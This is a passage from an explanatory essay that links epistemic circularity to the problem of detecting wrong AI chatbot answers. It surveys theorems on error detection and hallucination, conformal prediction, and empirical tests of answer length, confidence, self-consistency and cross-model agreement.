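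Cling later gave up his coherentist answer for a sceptical one. Earl Conee tried to avoid begging the question by starting only with how things seem, without assuming that any case or criterion is correct. In his version, people can use reflective equilibrium without first believing that it is a good method, just as a driver can keep to the speed limit without knowing what it is. They may eventually conclude that it is a good method, but they will have reached that conclusion by using it. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of circularity is harmless.

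### The fuel gauge

William Alston called such circularity "epistemic circularity". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, an argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion doesn't appear among the premises. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

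The best-known example comes from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it. In Titelbaum's retelling, she has no justification for believing that it is reliable and none for believing that it isn't. She reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge was right.
4. She repeats steps 1 to 3 on many days, with various readings, and the gauge is right every time.
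5. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief produced by a reliable process is justified, or counts as knowledge if it is true. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and induction are all reliable, so by the theory's standards she learns that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Vogel thinks this is absurd and rejects reliabilism.

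A little arithmetic shows what is wrong with her test. As with a detector's flags, each result multiplies the odds by a ratio of two probabilities:

odds after = odds before × Pr(match if reliable) ÷ Pr(match if unreliable)

Roxanne takes her belief about the tank from the gauge, so she will record a match every time, even if the needle is stuck. The probability of a perfect record is 1 whether or not the gauge is reliable, so the odds that it is reliable stay the same however many readings she takes. A reliabilist could reply that her evidence is the state of the tank itself, which she knows because the gauge is reliable. But a driver with a broken gauge would write down the same perfect record and could not notice the difference.

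Banning such reasoning altogether would lead back to Sextus's problem. Stewart Cohen discusses a principle that, in a strengthened form, would impose this ban: a source can give someone knowledge only if that person first knows that the source is reliable. Roxanne would then never get past step 2. But the principle applies to every other source as well. To learn that eyesight is reliable, people have to know that some of the things they see are really there. If they learn this from another source, they must first know that source is reliable, and they will soon run out of sources.

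Alston argues that nobody can show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without relying on it somewhere. He therefore accepts some circularity, and holds that a circular argument can still justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. He admits that this helps very little with choosing between sources, since a believer in crystal balls can make the same argument for them. At one stage he instead defended relying on the senses and memory on the practical ground that people have no real alternative.

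Others say the argument fails because it can't persuade anyone who doubts the gauge, since they will also doubt step 2. It can't persuade them, but that doesn't fully explain the case. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Roxanne simply doesn't know whether it is reliable, and she still seems to learn nothing. More recent work disagrees about how much of this reasoning to prohibit. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket ban is unwarranted because fairly modest restrictions are enough to stop Vogel's argument against reliabilism. Kallestrup argues that attempts to accept the knowledge Roxanne supposedly gains run into a more general form of circularity.

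The case for tolerating circularity is strong for perception as a whole but weak for fuel gauges. Nobody can check all of their senses without relying on them, but Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick, or compare it with the amount of fuel the pump delivers when she fills the tank. She would still be relying on her eyes, but a stuck needle would now show up as a mismatch. The probability of a match with an unreliable gauge would therefore fall below 1, so a match would be some evidence that the gauge is reliable.

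A source can fail some checks against itself, which makes those checks better than Roxanne's. Alvin Goldman imagines people whose eyesight is randomly unreliable. They would soon notice, because what they saw would be full of contradictions, but they might never notice if their eyesight were wrong in a systematic way. Checking a source for consistency can therefore expose random errors even without a second source, but it does little to expose errors that repeat.

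### A rule, a set of labels and a self-graded test

Suppose a hospital wants to use a chatbot for questions about drug interactions and needs to know which answers to trust.

The hospital could take the approach called methodism and adopt a rule in advance, such as trusting whatever the model repeats when asked several times. The rule has the advantage of working from the first day, in any subject, without anyone labelling anything. But the hospital would need a reason to choose repetition over, say, the length of the answer. It could argue that a guess is likely to change from one attempt to the next, while something the model has learned is not. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover misconceptions that the model has learned. To find out how common those are with drug interactions, somebody has to check repeated answers and count the wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues had to do much the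 same to show that their method works, using questions whose answers were already known.

The hospital could instead have its pharmacists label 500 answers and fit a detector to the labels, which is a particularist procedure. Chisholm imagines a sceptic asking why anyone who can already tell which beliefs are good needs a method for sorting them. The hospital needs one because its pharmacists have time to check 500 answers but not the next 10,000. The labels also avoid Roxanne's mistake, as long as the pharmacists' knowledge doesn't come from the model. If they look up difficult cases by asking the same chatbot, they repeat her mistake. Asking a different chatbot is better, but how much better depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

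Labels can be wrong too, because pharmacists and the people who write answer keys make errors. Moore's case is also somewhat stronger than the hospital's, since he was talking about his own hand, whereas the hospital's managers must take the pharmacists' word for the labels. Cardinal Mercier, whose work helped to interest Chisholm in the problem, held that an ultimate criterion can't rest on an outside authority, because people can doubt the authority as well. But the managers only need labels that are more trustworthy than the chatbot, not an ultimate criterion. How carefully they should check the labels depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so labels for drug interactions need more checking than answers to a pub quiz.

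Finally, the hospital could ask the model to grade its own answers. In the worst version, the model compares each answer with what it already believes and finds that they agree. This is Roxanne's procedure, and it would give the model full marks whatever its accuracy. In a better version, the model answers every question again from scratch, and an answer counts as right if the new one matches. Suppose that 200 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, 80 from random slips that never recur and 120 from misconceptions that recur every time, and that the correct answers always stay the same.

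| | Answers | Marked right by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong, random slip | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong, repeated misconception | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 |

The model's grading puts its accuracy at 92%, but the true figure is 80%. The grading still has some value, because 13% of the answers it passes are wrong, compared with 20% of all the model's answers. But the test can't show how many misconceptions remain, because the model would pass every one whether there were 20 or 400.

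Models grade their own answers better when checking an answer takes a different ability from producing it. A model that claims 8,633 is 89 times 97 can check this by multiplying the two numbers, which is much easier than finding them. If a calculator does the multiplication, the check no longer depends on the model. Few answers about drug interactions can be checked this way.

The hospital might also revise its labels and its detector in light of each other, as in reflective equilibrium. Suppose the detector agrees with the pharmacists on 900 of 1,000 answers. The pharmacists re-examine the 100 disagreements and decide that they were wrong about 30, so agreement rises from 90% to 93%. These corrections may all be right, but re-examining only disagreements can never lower the detector's score, and it misses any answer that the pharmacists and the detector both got wrong. To find those errors,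 the pharmacists would also have to re-examine a random sample of the agreements, preferably without seeing the detector's results.

None of these procedures would satisfy Sextus, who could ask the pharmacists how they know that their own sources are reliable. Expert labels do avoid the narrower circle of relying on the chatbot to judge its own reliability, but only where there are experts. If the hospital's lawyers want to use the same detector on questions of case law, they can label some legal answers and test the detector on them. Without labels, they can only infer from its success in other subjects that it will work in theirs. That inference gets stronger as the detector succeeds in more subjects, especially very different ones. For questions that no expert can answer yet, labelled cases can support the detector's use only through this kind of inference.

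## What has been proved about detecting errors automatically?

The hospital's pharmacists had to label both right and wrong answers. In 2025, computer scientists proved a theorem about whether a detector could learn to detect errors from right answers alone. They adapted a game that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study whether a learner could identify a language only from examples of correct sentences.

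### Learning from true statements only

In the version for error detection, K is the set of true statements and G is the set of statements that an AI system may output. The detector doesn't know K, but it has a list of candidates, possibly infinite, and K is one of them. The game goes like this:

1. An adversary picks K from the list and reveals true statements one at a time. The adversary can choose any order and repeat statements, but every statement in K has to appear eventually.
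2. After each statement, the detector outputs "errs" or "never errs". "Never errs" is correct if G lies entirely inside K.
3. The detector succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on. Nobody has to know when it has reached that point.

The detector can also look up whether a given statement belongs to G or to any candidate on the list, without having to compute the answer. Its only obstacle is therefore a lack of evidence about which candidate is K, not the undecidability that Popper relied on.

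The theorem is that a detector can always succeed on a list of candidates exactly when a learner could identify K in the limit, meaning that the learner's guess eventually becomes K and stays K.

One direction of the proof is easy. Given such a learner, the detector checks more and more of the system's possible outputs against the learner's current guess. Once the guess has settled on K, the detector will eventually find any false statement in G.

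For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. A learner can go down the list of candidates, treating each one as if it were an AI system and using the detector to check whether it errs. A candidate that lacks some true statement drops out when that statement appears. A candidate that contains all of K plus something false drops out when the detector's verdict on it settles on "errs". Eventually, the first candidate left is K.

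Whether a learner can identify K depends on the list of candidates. Let numbers stand for statements, and suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. You can tell which candidate K is from its smallest number, which has to appear at some point. So a detector can check whether the system outputs anything that isn't a multiple of the smallest number seen so far.

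Now suppose K is either all the natural numbers or {1, ..., n} for some n, and the system may output any natural number. The system never errs if K is all the natural numbers, but it errs if K ends at some n.

The adversary shows the number 1 repeatedly until the detector outputs "errs", then shows 2 until it outputs "errs" again, then 3, and so on. If the detector outputs "errs" only finitely many times, or never, the sequence stays at some number n forever. K is then {1, ..., n}, and the detector is wrong from that point on. If the detector outputs "errs" infinitely often, the sequence lists every number. K is then the whole set and the system never errs, so the detector fails in this case too.

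More computing power wouldn't help, because any finite collection of true examples is consistent both with K (the set of true statements) containing every statement and with K containing none after the last example.

Labelled false examples remove the difficulty. Suppose the adversary must present every possible statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector can output "never errs" until it sees a statement in G labelled false, and "errs" from then on. If K is {1, ..., n}, the number n + 1 will eventually appear with the label "false", whereas if K contains every number, no false label ever appears. The same rule works for any list of candidates, without using the list.

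### Limits of the theorem

The rule for labelled examples catches an error only after somebody has marked that exact statement as false. It doesn't learn any feature that false statements share, so it gives no reason to think that labels from medicine would help with case law. The theorem does support the particularist's view that, at least for some lists of candidates, a detector needs cases somebody has already judged, including errors. But it assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and eventually cover everything.

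The impossibility result also concerns only whether a system *ever* errs, and today's chatbots are already known to err. A user normally wants to know whether one particular statement is true, and true examples are enough for that in the limit. The detector can output "false" until the statement appears among the true examples, and "true" afterwards. If the statement is true, it will eventually appear and every later verdict will be right, while if it's false, every verdict is right from the start. The same rule works for any finite number of statements at once.

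The rule satisfies the mathematical definition of success but is almost useless as a criterion, because nobody can say how long a true statement will take to appear, and until it does, the rule rejects it along with the false ones. Someone who applied the rule to the opening year of the Bob Marley museum would reject both 1986 and 1987 until a reliable record of the opening turned up, and could then read the date from that record.

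Like undecidability, the theorem does not rule out detectors that are usually right. The adversary can present the examples in the most misleading order, and a detector fails if its verdicts never settle, however rare its mistakes are.

### From judging statements to producing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem relating how often a base model produces errors to how well it could tell valid statements from errors. A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate the distribution of text in a huge collection.

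They divide the plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items in the test are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any base model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The result is:

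error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it gets wrong. The term δ is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

The formula follows in a few steps:

1. Twice the misclassification rate is the share of training text below the threshold plus the share of all errors above it.
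2. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|. So the share of errors above the threshold can't exceed the total probability that the model gives them.
3. The share of training text below the threshold differs by δ from the share of the model's output below it. That output consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid statements make up at most |V|/|E|.
4. Adding these up, twice the misclassification rate is at most the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

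For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the question-and-answer version of the theorem is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misclassified 30% of the test items and δ were 2%, at least 57% of its answers would be wrong.

Misclassification is hard to avoid for birthdays because there is no pattern to learn. You can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday from a million other people's. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen.

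The 20% is approximate, because the exact bound subtracts 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last term shrinks as N grows. Even if δ is zero, the bound is only about 7.7% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher bound for facts like these.

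Other errors have different causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out letter by letter, gets this right. Counting letters follows a simple pattern, but DeepSeek-V3 was bad at it. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text, and they fail on problems that no computer can solve quickly. This variety makes it less likely that all errors share a single feature. There could still be a shared indicator, such as uncertainty, since a model might be uncertain about both birthdays and letter counts. But that indicator could miss misconceptions the model has learned.

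The theorem is consistent with an AI system that never errs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. The bound is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later stages of training have other aims and can increase δ again. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after those stages largely to tests that reward guessing.

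By the same formula, a base model with a 4% error rate would misclassify at most 2% of the items in the Is-It-Valid test if the other two terms were negligible. This does not mean it would detect its own errors as well, because the errors in the test are random and a detector has to deal with the ones the model actually makes. The model gives some of those errors a high probability, so the threshold classifies them as valid. For example, a model that often gave KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib might reject nearly every other wrong mutation and still accept that one.

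### Guarantees on average and case by case

Instead of asking for a detector that is always right, someone might settle for a guaranteed error rate. A technique called conformal prediction can provide this. It outputs a set of possible answers to each question and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In outline, the simplest version works as follows:

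1. Take a model and 99 questions with known answers that played no part in fitting it.
2. Give each known answer a score for how badly the model's prediction missed it. For a numerical prediction, this could be the distance between the predicted and actual values.
3. Use the 95th smallest of the 99 scores as a threshold.
4. For a new question, output every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

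If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it lands in the first 95 is 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. The result holds however good or bad the model is and whatever the questions are about, though a bad model produces larger sets.

However, this guarantee holds only on average across questions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If 5% of her patients are under 25, her predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

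Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, found a milder version of this in a spam filter. With a target error rate of 5%, the filter's error rate averaged 5.75% over eight runs, but it was 3.6% for genuine emails and 9.1% for spam. When Vovk calibrated the two kinds of message separately, both rates were about 5.1%.

A 95% guarantee for every single case would be better, but Vovk proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. His proof builds on a similar result in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Such a guarantee would make a method useless in any case so specific that the probability of it recurring exactly is zero. If the method chooses from a fixed list of answers, it must include each answer at least 95% of the time, however absurd the answer is. If it predicts a range for a number, the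 range will usually have to be infinite.

Two worlds could be identical except for the answer to one new question, which is A in the first and B in the second. Unless that question is among the labelled examples, the data are the same in both worlds, so the method must treat them the same way. To keep its guarantee in both, it must nearly always include A and nearly always include B. The same goes for every other possible answer. This resembles the Academics' argument about false twins, which also relies on two things that can't be told apart, such as two eggs.

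The theorem doesn't strictly cover questions typed into a chatbot, because the same question can occur twice, but the reasoning is nearly the same. If a question has a 1% chance of being among the labelled examples, a method with a 95% guarantee for every question must list each possible answer at least 94% of the time. Most detailed questions about a patient or a contract probably have a much smaller chance of being among the examples. A method could meet the requirement by listing every possible answer 95% of the time and none the rest of the time, but it would be useless in practice.

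Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement: 95% for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, rather than for every individual. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% overall. Even if all the errors fell on a single group of that size, they would affect only 5% of it. But this makes the predictions much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that when cases vary continuously, no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes bizarre ones that nobody would think to define, such as all the patients for whom the method happens to do badly.

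Guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. For example, a detector calibrated separately for medical, legal and coding questions could have a 95% guarantee for each. Vovk suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 examples, and Barber and colleagues show more generally that the possible groupings must be simple relative to the amount of data. More recently, researchers have accepted the limit and looked for weaker guarantees that are still useful. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews several relaxed targets, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) says that guarantees for groups and similar conditions can "partially" bypass the impossibility result.

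Another approach is to assume that similar questions have similar chances of a wrong answer. Examples near a new question are then evidence about it, and with enough data the guarantee for individual cases can become nearly exact. Lei and Wasserman construct a method of this kind. The assumption is plausible for blood pressure, which presumably doesn't change abruptly between patients aged 40 and 41. It is less plausible for birthdays, or for the targets of two cancer drugs with similar names.

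None of these guarantees automatically carries over to a new kind of question. The ranking argument holds only if the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, so a threshold set on general knowledge questions guarantees nothing about case law. Conformal prediction is therefore consistent with the claim that one method can be refitted to each subject, but it doesn't support the claim that the same fixed indicators work across subjects.

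### A broader impossibility claim

Some authors argue that errors are unavoidable in principle. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, recounts a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function, so each must get something wrong. He also cites work by Suzuki and colleagues showing that errors can be made negligibly rare with enough good training data. These results are compatible because a model that must make some errors can still make them very rarely.

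Karpowicz's own argument is different. He pictures a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. He wants the process that combines their bids to have four properties:

- It reports the components' knowledge truthfully.
- It creates no more confidence than the components supply.
- It keeps every relevant component involved.
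- It gives the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

His theorem is that no process can have all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold. He proves versions of it for an idealized auction, for components that output probabilities, and for the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

The theorems are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The first two depend on conditions that may not hold for a given question, and Karpowicz says he has not proved that every model or every question must fail. The version for probabilities applies only when two components give different probabilities to the word that actually comes next, and it rests on Jensen's inequality. Suppose one component gives that word a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, they score 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. Averaging their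 forecasts gives 50%, with a penalty of 0.69. The gap of 0.51 would be zero if the components agreed, but it is the same size whether the word makes the sentence true or false. In this example, combining the forecasts also made the prediction better than the components were on average.

The second property is the most doubtful of the four, because combining evidence should often produce more confidence than any one source has. If two independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time and give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, someone who started with even odds should be about 94% confident in that answer. Karpowicz more or less concedes this, because another of his theorems shows that meaningful reasoning can't strictly conserve information, and he concludes that strict conservation is the wrong way to make models safe. The fourth property is also doubtful. In his example, a model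 knows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. Saying exactly that would be truthful and use everything the model knows. He counts this answer as falling short because users may find it irritating and unsatisfying, which may be a commercial problem but doesn't make the answer an error.

In the transformer version, the gap does not require disagreement. Under the accounting rule Karpowicz chooses, the gap is positive however the model's scores are divided among its components, so its presence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its size might conceivably help, but the size depends on how the analyst divides up the model, and the theorem does not relate it to whether the answer is correct. Karpowicz says that the excess confidence can accompany a correct answer.

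His distinction between truth and support is more useful for detection. Given a body of accepted evidence, a program can sometimes check whether an answer follows from it without knowing whether the answer is true. He notes that a supported answer can be false if the evidence is wrong, and that a true answer can lack support. He also says that in the worst case no signal inside a model can guarantee that a statement is true. This is plausible because a model trained on a consistent but false record could be in the same internal state as one trained on an accurate record. But the worst case may be rare, and only experiments can show how informative a model's wording, confidence or internal states are on ordinary questions.

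## Do wording, confidence or agreement reveal a wrong answer?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can look at its wording, ask the model how sure it is, ask the same question again, or ask a different model. None of these checks requires knowing the right answer, and people can try them on almost any subject. Researchers have tested all four as indicators of wrong answers, but mostly on small, publicly downloadable models that are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

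### Wording and length

The tone of a model's answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, as the two answers about sotorasib showed. However, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that the length of an answer alone often detects errors as well as much more complicated methods do. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and their lengths varied more.

One likely reason is that a longer answer contains more claims. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 90% chance of being entirely right, but one with 40 claims has a 45% chance. Length can therefore predict that an answer contains an error without helping to locate it.

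In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, longer answers were generally more likely to contain an error. Length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.782 overall and about 0.90 for some individual models. Of the longest fifth of answers, 97% contained an error. But the shortest fifth had a higher error rate than the next shortest (59% against 35%), largely because one model wrote short answers that were often wrong. On narrow questions, where every answer was short, the AUROC fell to 0.449, slightly worse than chance.

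Readers seem to treat length as a sign that an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues had models explain the same answers at different lengths, from a median of 9 words to a median of between 64 and 115, depending on the model. Participants trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, although the answer was no more likely to be right. The longer explanations also didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their ratings was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

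Explicit expressions of doubt were more useful. Participants trusted answers worded "I am somewhat sure" more than those worded "I am not sure", and trusted "I am sure" most. In a simulation, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. These ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. The wording helped here because it conveyed the model's probability, so it could be no more informative than that probability.

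### Token probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to each. If it has learned a fact well, it should give the tokens that state the fact a high probability. Perplexity is a standard way to combine these probabilities into one score:

perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of the token probabilities)

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 100%, and higher values mean less confidence. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.632 for perplexity on commonsense questions answered by a small Llama model.

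Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide uncertainty about the one that matters. Suppose a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token answer a probability of 99% each, but gives the decisive one, the last letter of "KRAS G12D", only 50%. The perplexity is 1.08. An answer in which every token gets 92% has a perplexity of 1.09, so it looks slightly less certain, even though the first answer is much less certain about the mutation. Perplexity also mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model may give one mutation a very high probability but spread its probability over several ways to begin the sentence.

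In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues avoided both problems by showing a model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and recording the probability the model assigned to "true". Steyvers and colleagues used the same method on GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions and got an AUROC of 0.78.

Other models' probabilities barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. On trivia questions, its average confidence was 95.1% for right answers and 95.0% for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.502, where 0.5 is chance.

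### Stated confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it as a number. This works even when a company doesn't publish token probabilities, so researchers can use it to test the leading commercial models.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. The last column below shows the score each model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

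| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three models did much better than they would have by giving the same confidence every time, so their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Flash-Lite did almost exactly as well as it would have by giving 90% every time. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

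Calibration also changes with the task, so a model that is well calibrated on one task can be overconfident on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether a portrait was real or AI-generated. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested the same model on questions it had to answer as an agent. It stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

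In the second test, the model nearly always stated a confidence between 90 and 100. In the harder of the two conditions, it gave 118 answers in that range, of which 22 were wrong, and five answers between 60 and 89, of which four were wrong. Lower confidence therefore seemed to indicate a likely error, but the model stated it so rarely that most errors still came with a confidence of 90 or above. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was better calibrated.

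The confidence numbers models give also depend on the prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. With a new set of prompts, every model tested was better calibrated and used a wider range of numbers. A confidence threshold is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the model.

Stated confidence can be informative even where no one yet knows the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then attempted 87 of them. The probabilities ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 would be chance. This is impressive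 because leaving out the problems it considered hopeless probably made the ranking harder. But the probabilities predicted whether it would succeed, which is not quite the same as confidence that a finished answer is right.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a guess is likely to change if someone asks the same question ten times. Comparing the exact words would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement, however. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, compares meanings instead:

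1. Ask the question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, using a second language model to decide.
3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Add up −p ln p over all the groups.

If nine of ten answers mean one thing and the tenth means another, the semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If the answers split 4–3–3, the entropy is about 1.09. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. A detector with a threshold of 0.7, for example, would accept the 9–1 split and flag the 4–3–3 split.

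If the model gives KRAS G12C, the correct target of sotorasib, nine times and G12D once, the detector correctly accepts the majority answer. But if it gives G12D nine times and G12C once, the score is still 0.33, and the detector accepts a wrong answer. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so no threshold can separate these two cases. The method was meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Its usefulness therefore depends on how many errors are of that kind.

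Darshan and colleagues measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They asked four models questions from three collections, three times each, and looked at the questions a model got wrong every time. In 16% to 77% of these cases, depending on the model and the collection, the model gave the same wrong answer all three times. For example, one model said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when he plays football. In other cases, the wrong answers varied. When asked who composed the music for *The Mission*, a model answered "various", then James Horner, then The Doors (it was Ennio Morricone).

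Disagreement separated the varying errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but repeated errors with only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then tested how well disagreement detects them. They therefore kept the same two groups and measured how much the full responses differed in vocabulary or overall meaning. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and collection, with an AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower. For LLaDA and Dream, another model of the same type, a detector that used only the steps by which the model had filled in a single answer still reached 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors.

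The mixture of repeated and other errors can explain much of the variation in a detector's score. On trivia questions, 77% of LLaDA's errors were repeated. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.51 for those and 0.96 for the rest, for a weighted average of 0.61. Only 30% of Dream's errors on trivia were repeated. With that mixture, LLaDA's overall AUROC would have been 0.83, even though the detector would have been no better at detecting either kind of error.

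Agreement also gets harder to measure as answers get longer. Liu and colleagues point out that a reasoning problem can have many valid solutions, so two very different responses may both be right. Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem for arithmetic, but not for a legal argument or a treatment plan.

### Agreement among different models

A second model might expose errors that the first one always repeats. Darshan and colleagues found some evidence for this. LLaDA and Dream got the same 347 questions wrong, and LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of them. Dream's wrong answers varied on 181 of those 248, so asking Dream as well would have given a warning.

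Comparing answers from different models only helps to reveal errors if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

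Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 80% of its four-option questions right, and their errors are independent and spread randomly across the wrong options. When they agree, they will be right 98% of the time. Now suppose they find the same questions hard, so both are wrong on 15% of questions instead of 4%, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. When they agree, they will be right only 89% of the time. That is still better than the 80% for either model alone, but their shared answer is wrong more than five times as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

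The same problem affects the common practice of grading one model with another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key and found that this judge overrated every weaker model, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It especially overrated models from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

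### The same indicators in different domains

*HalluScan*, published in May 2026, tested six methods of detecting wrong answers on several kinds of question. It used 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Averaged over methods and models, the AUROC was 0.660 on commonsense questions, where 2.5% of the answers were wrong. It was 0.600 on TruthfulQA, where 93% were wrong, and 0.545 on questions taken from Google searches, where 74% were wrong.

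These averages are better than the raw scores because *HalluScan* first reversed the scores of three of the six methods, including semantic entropy. Those three tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. The paper suggests this is because small models tend to repeat the same popular misconception when they are wrong, but phrase right answers in various ways.

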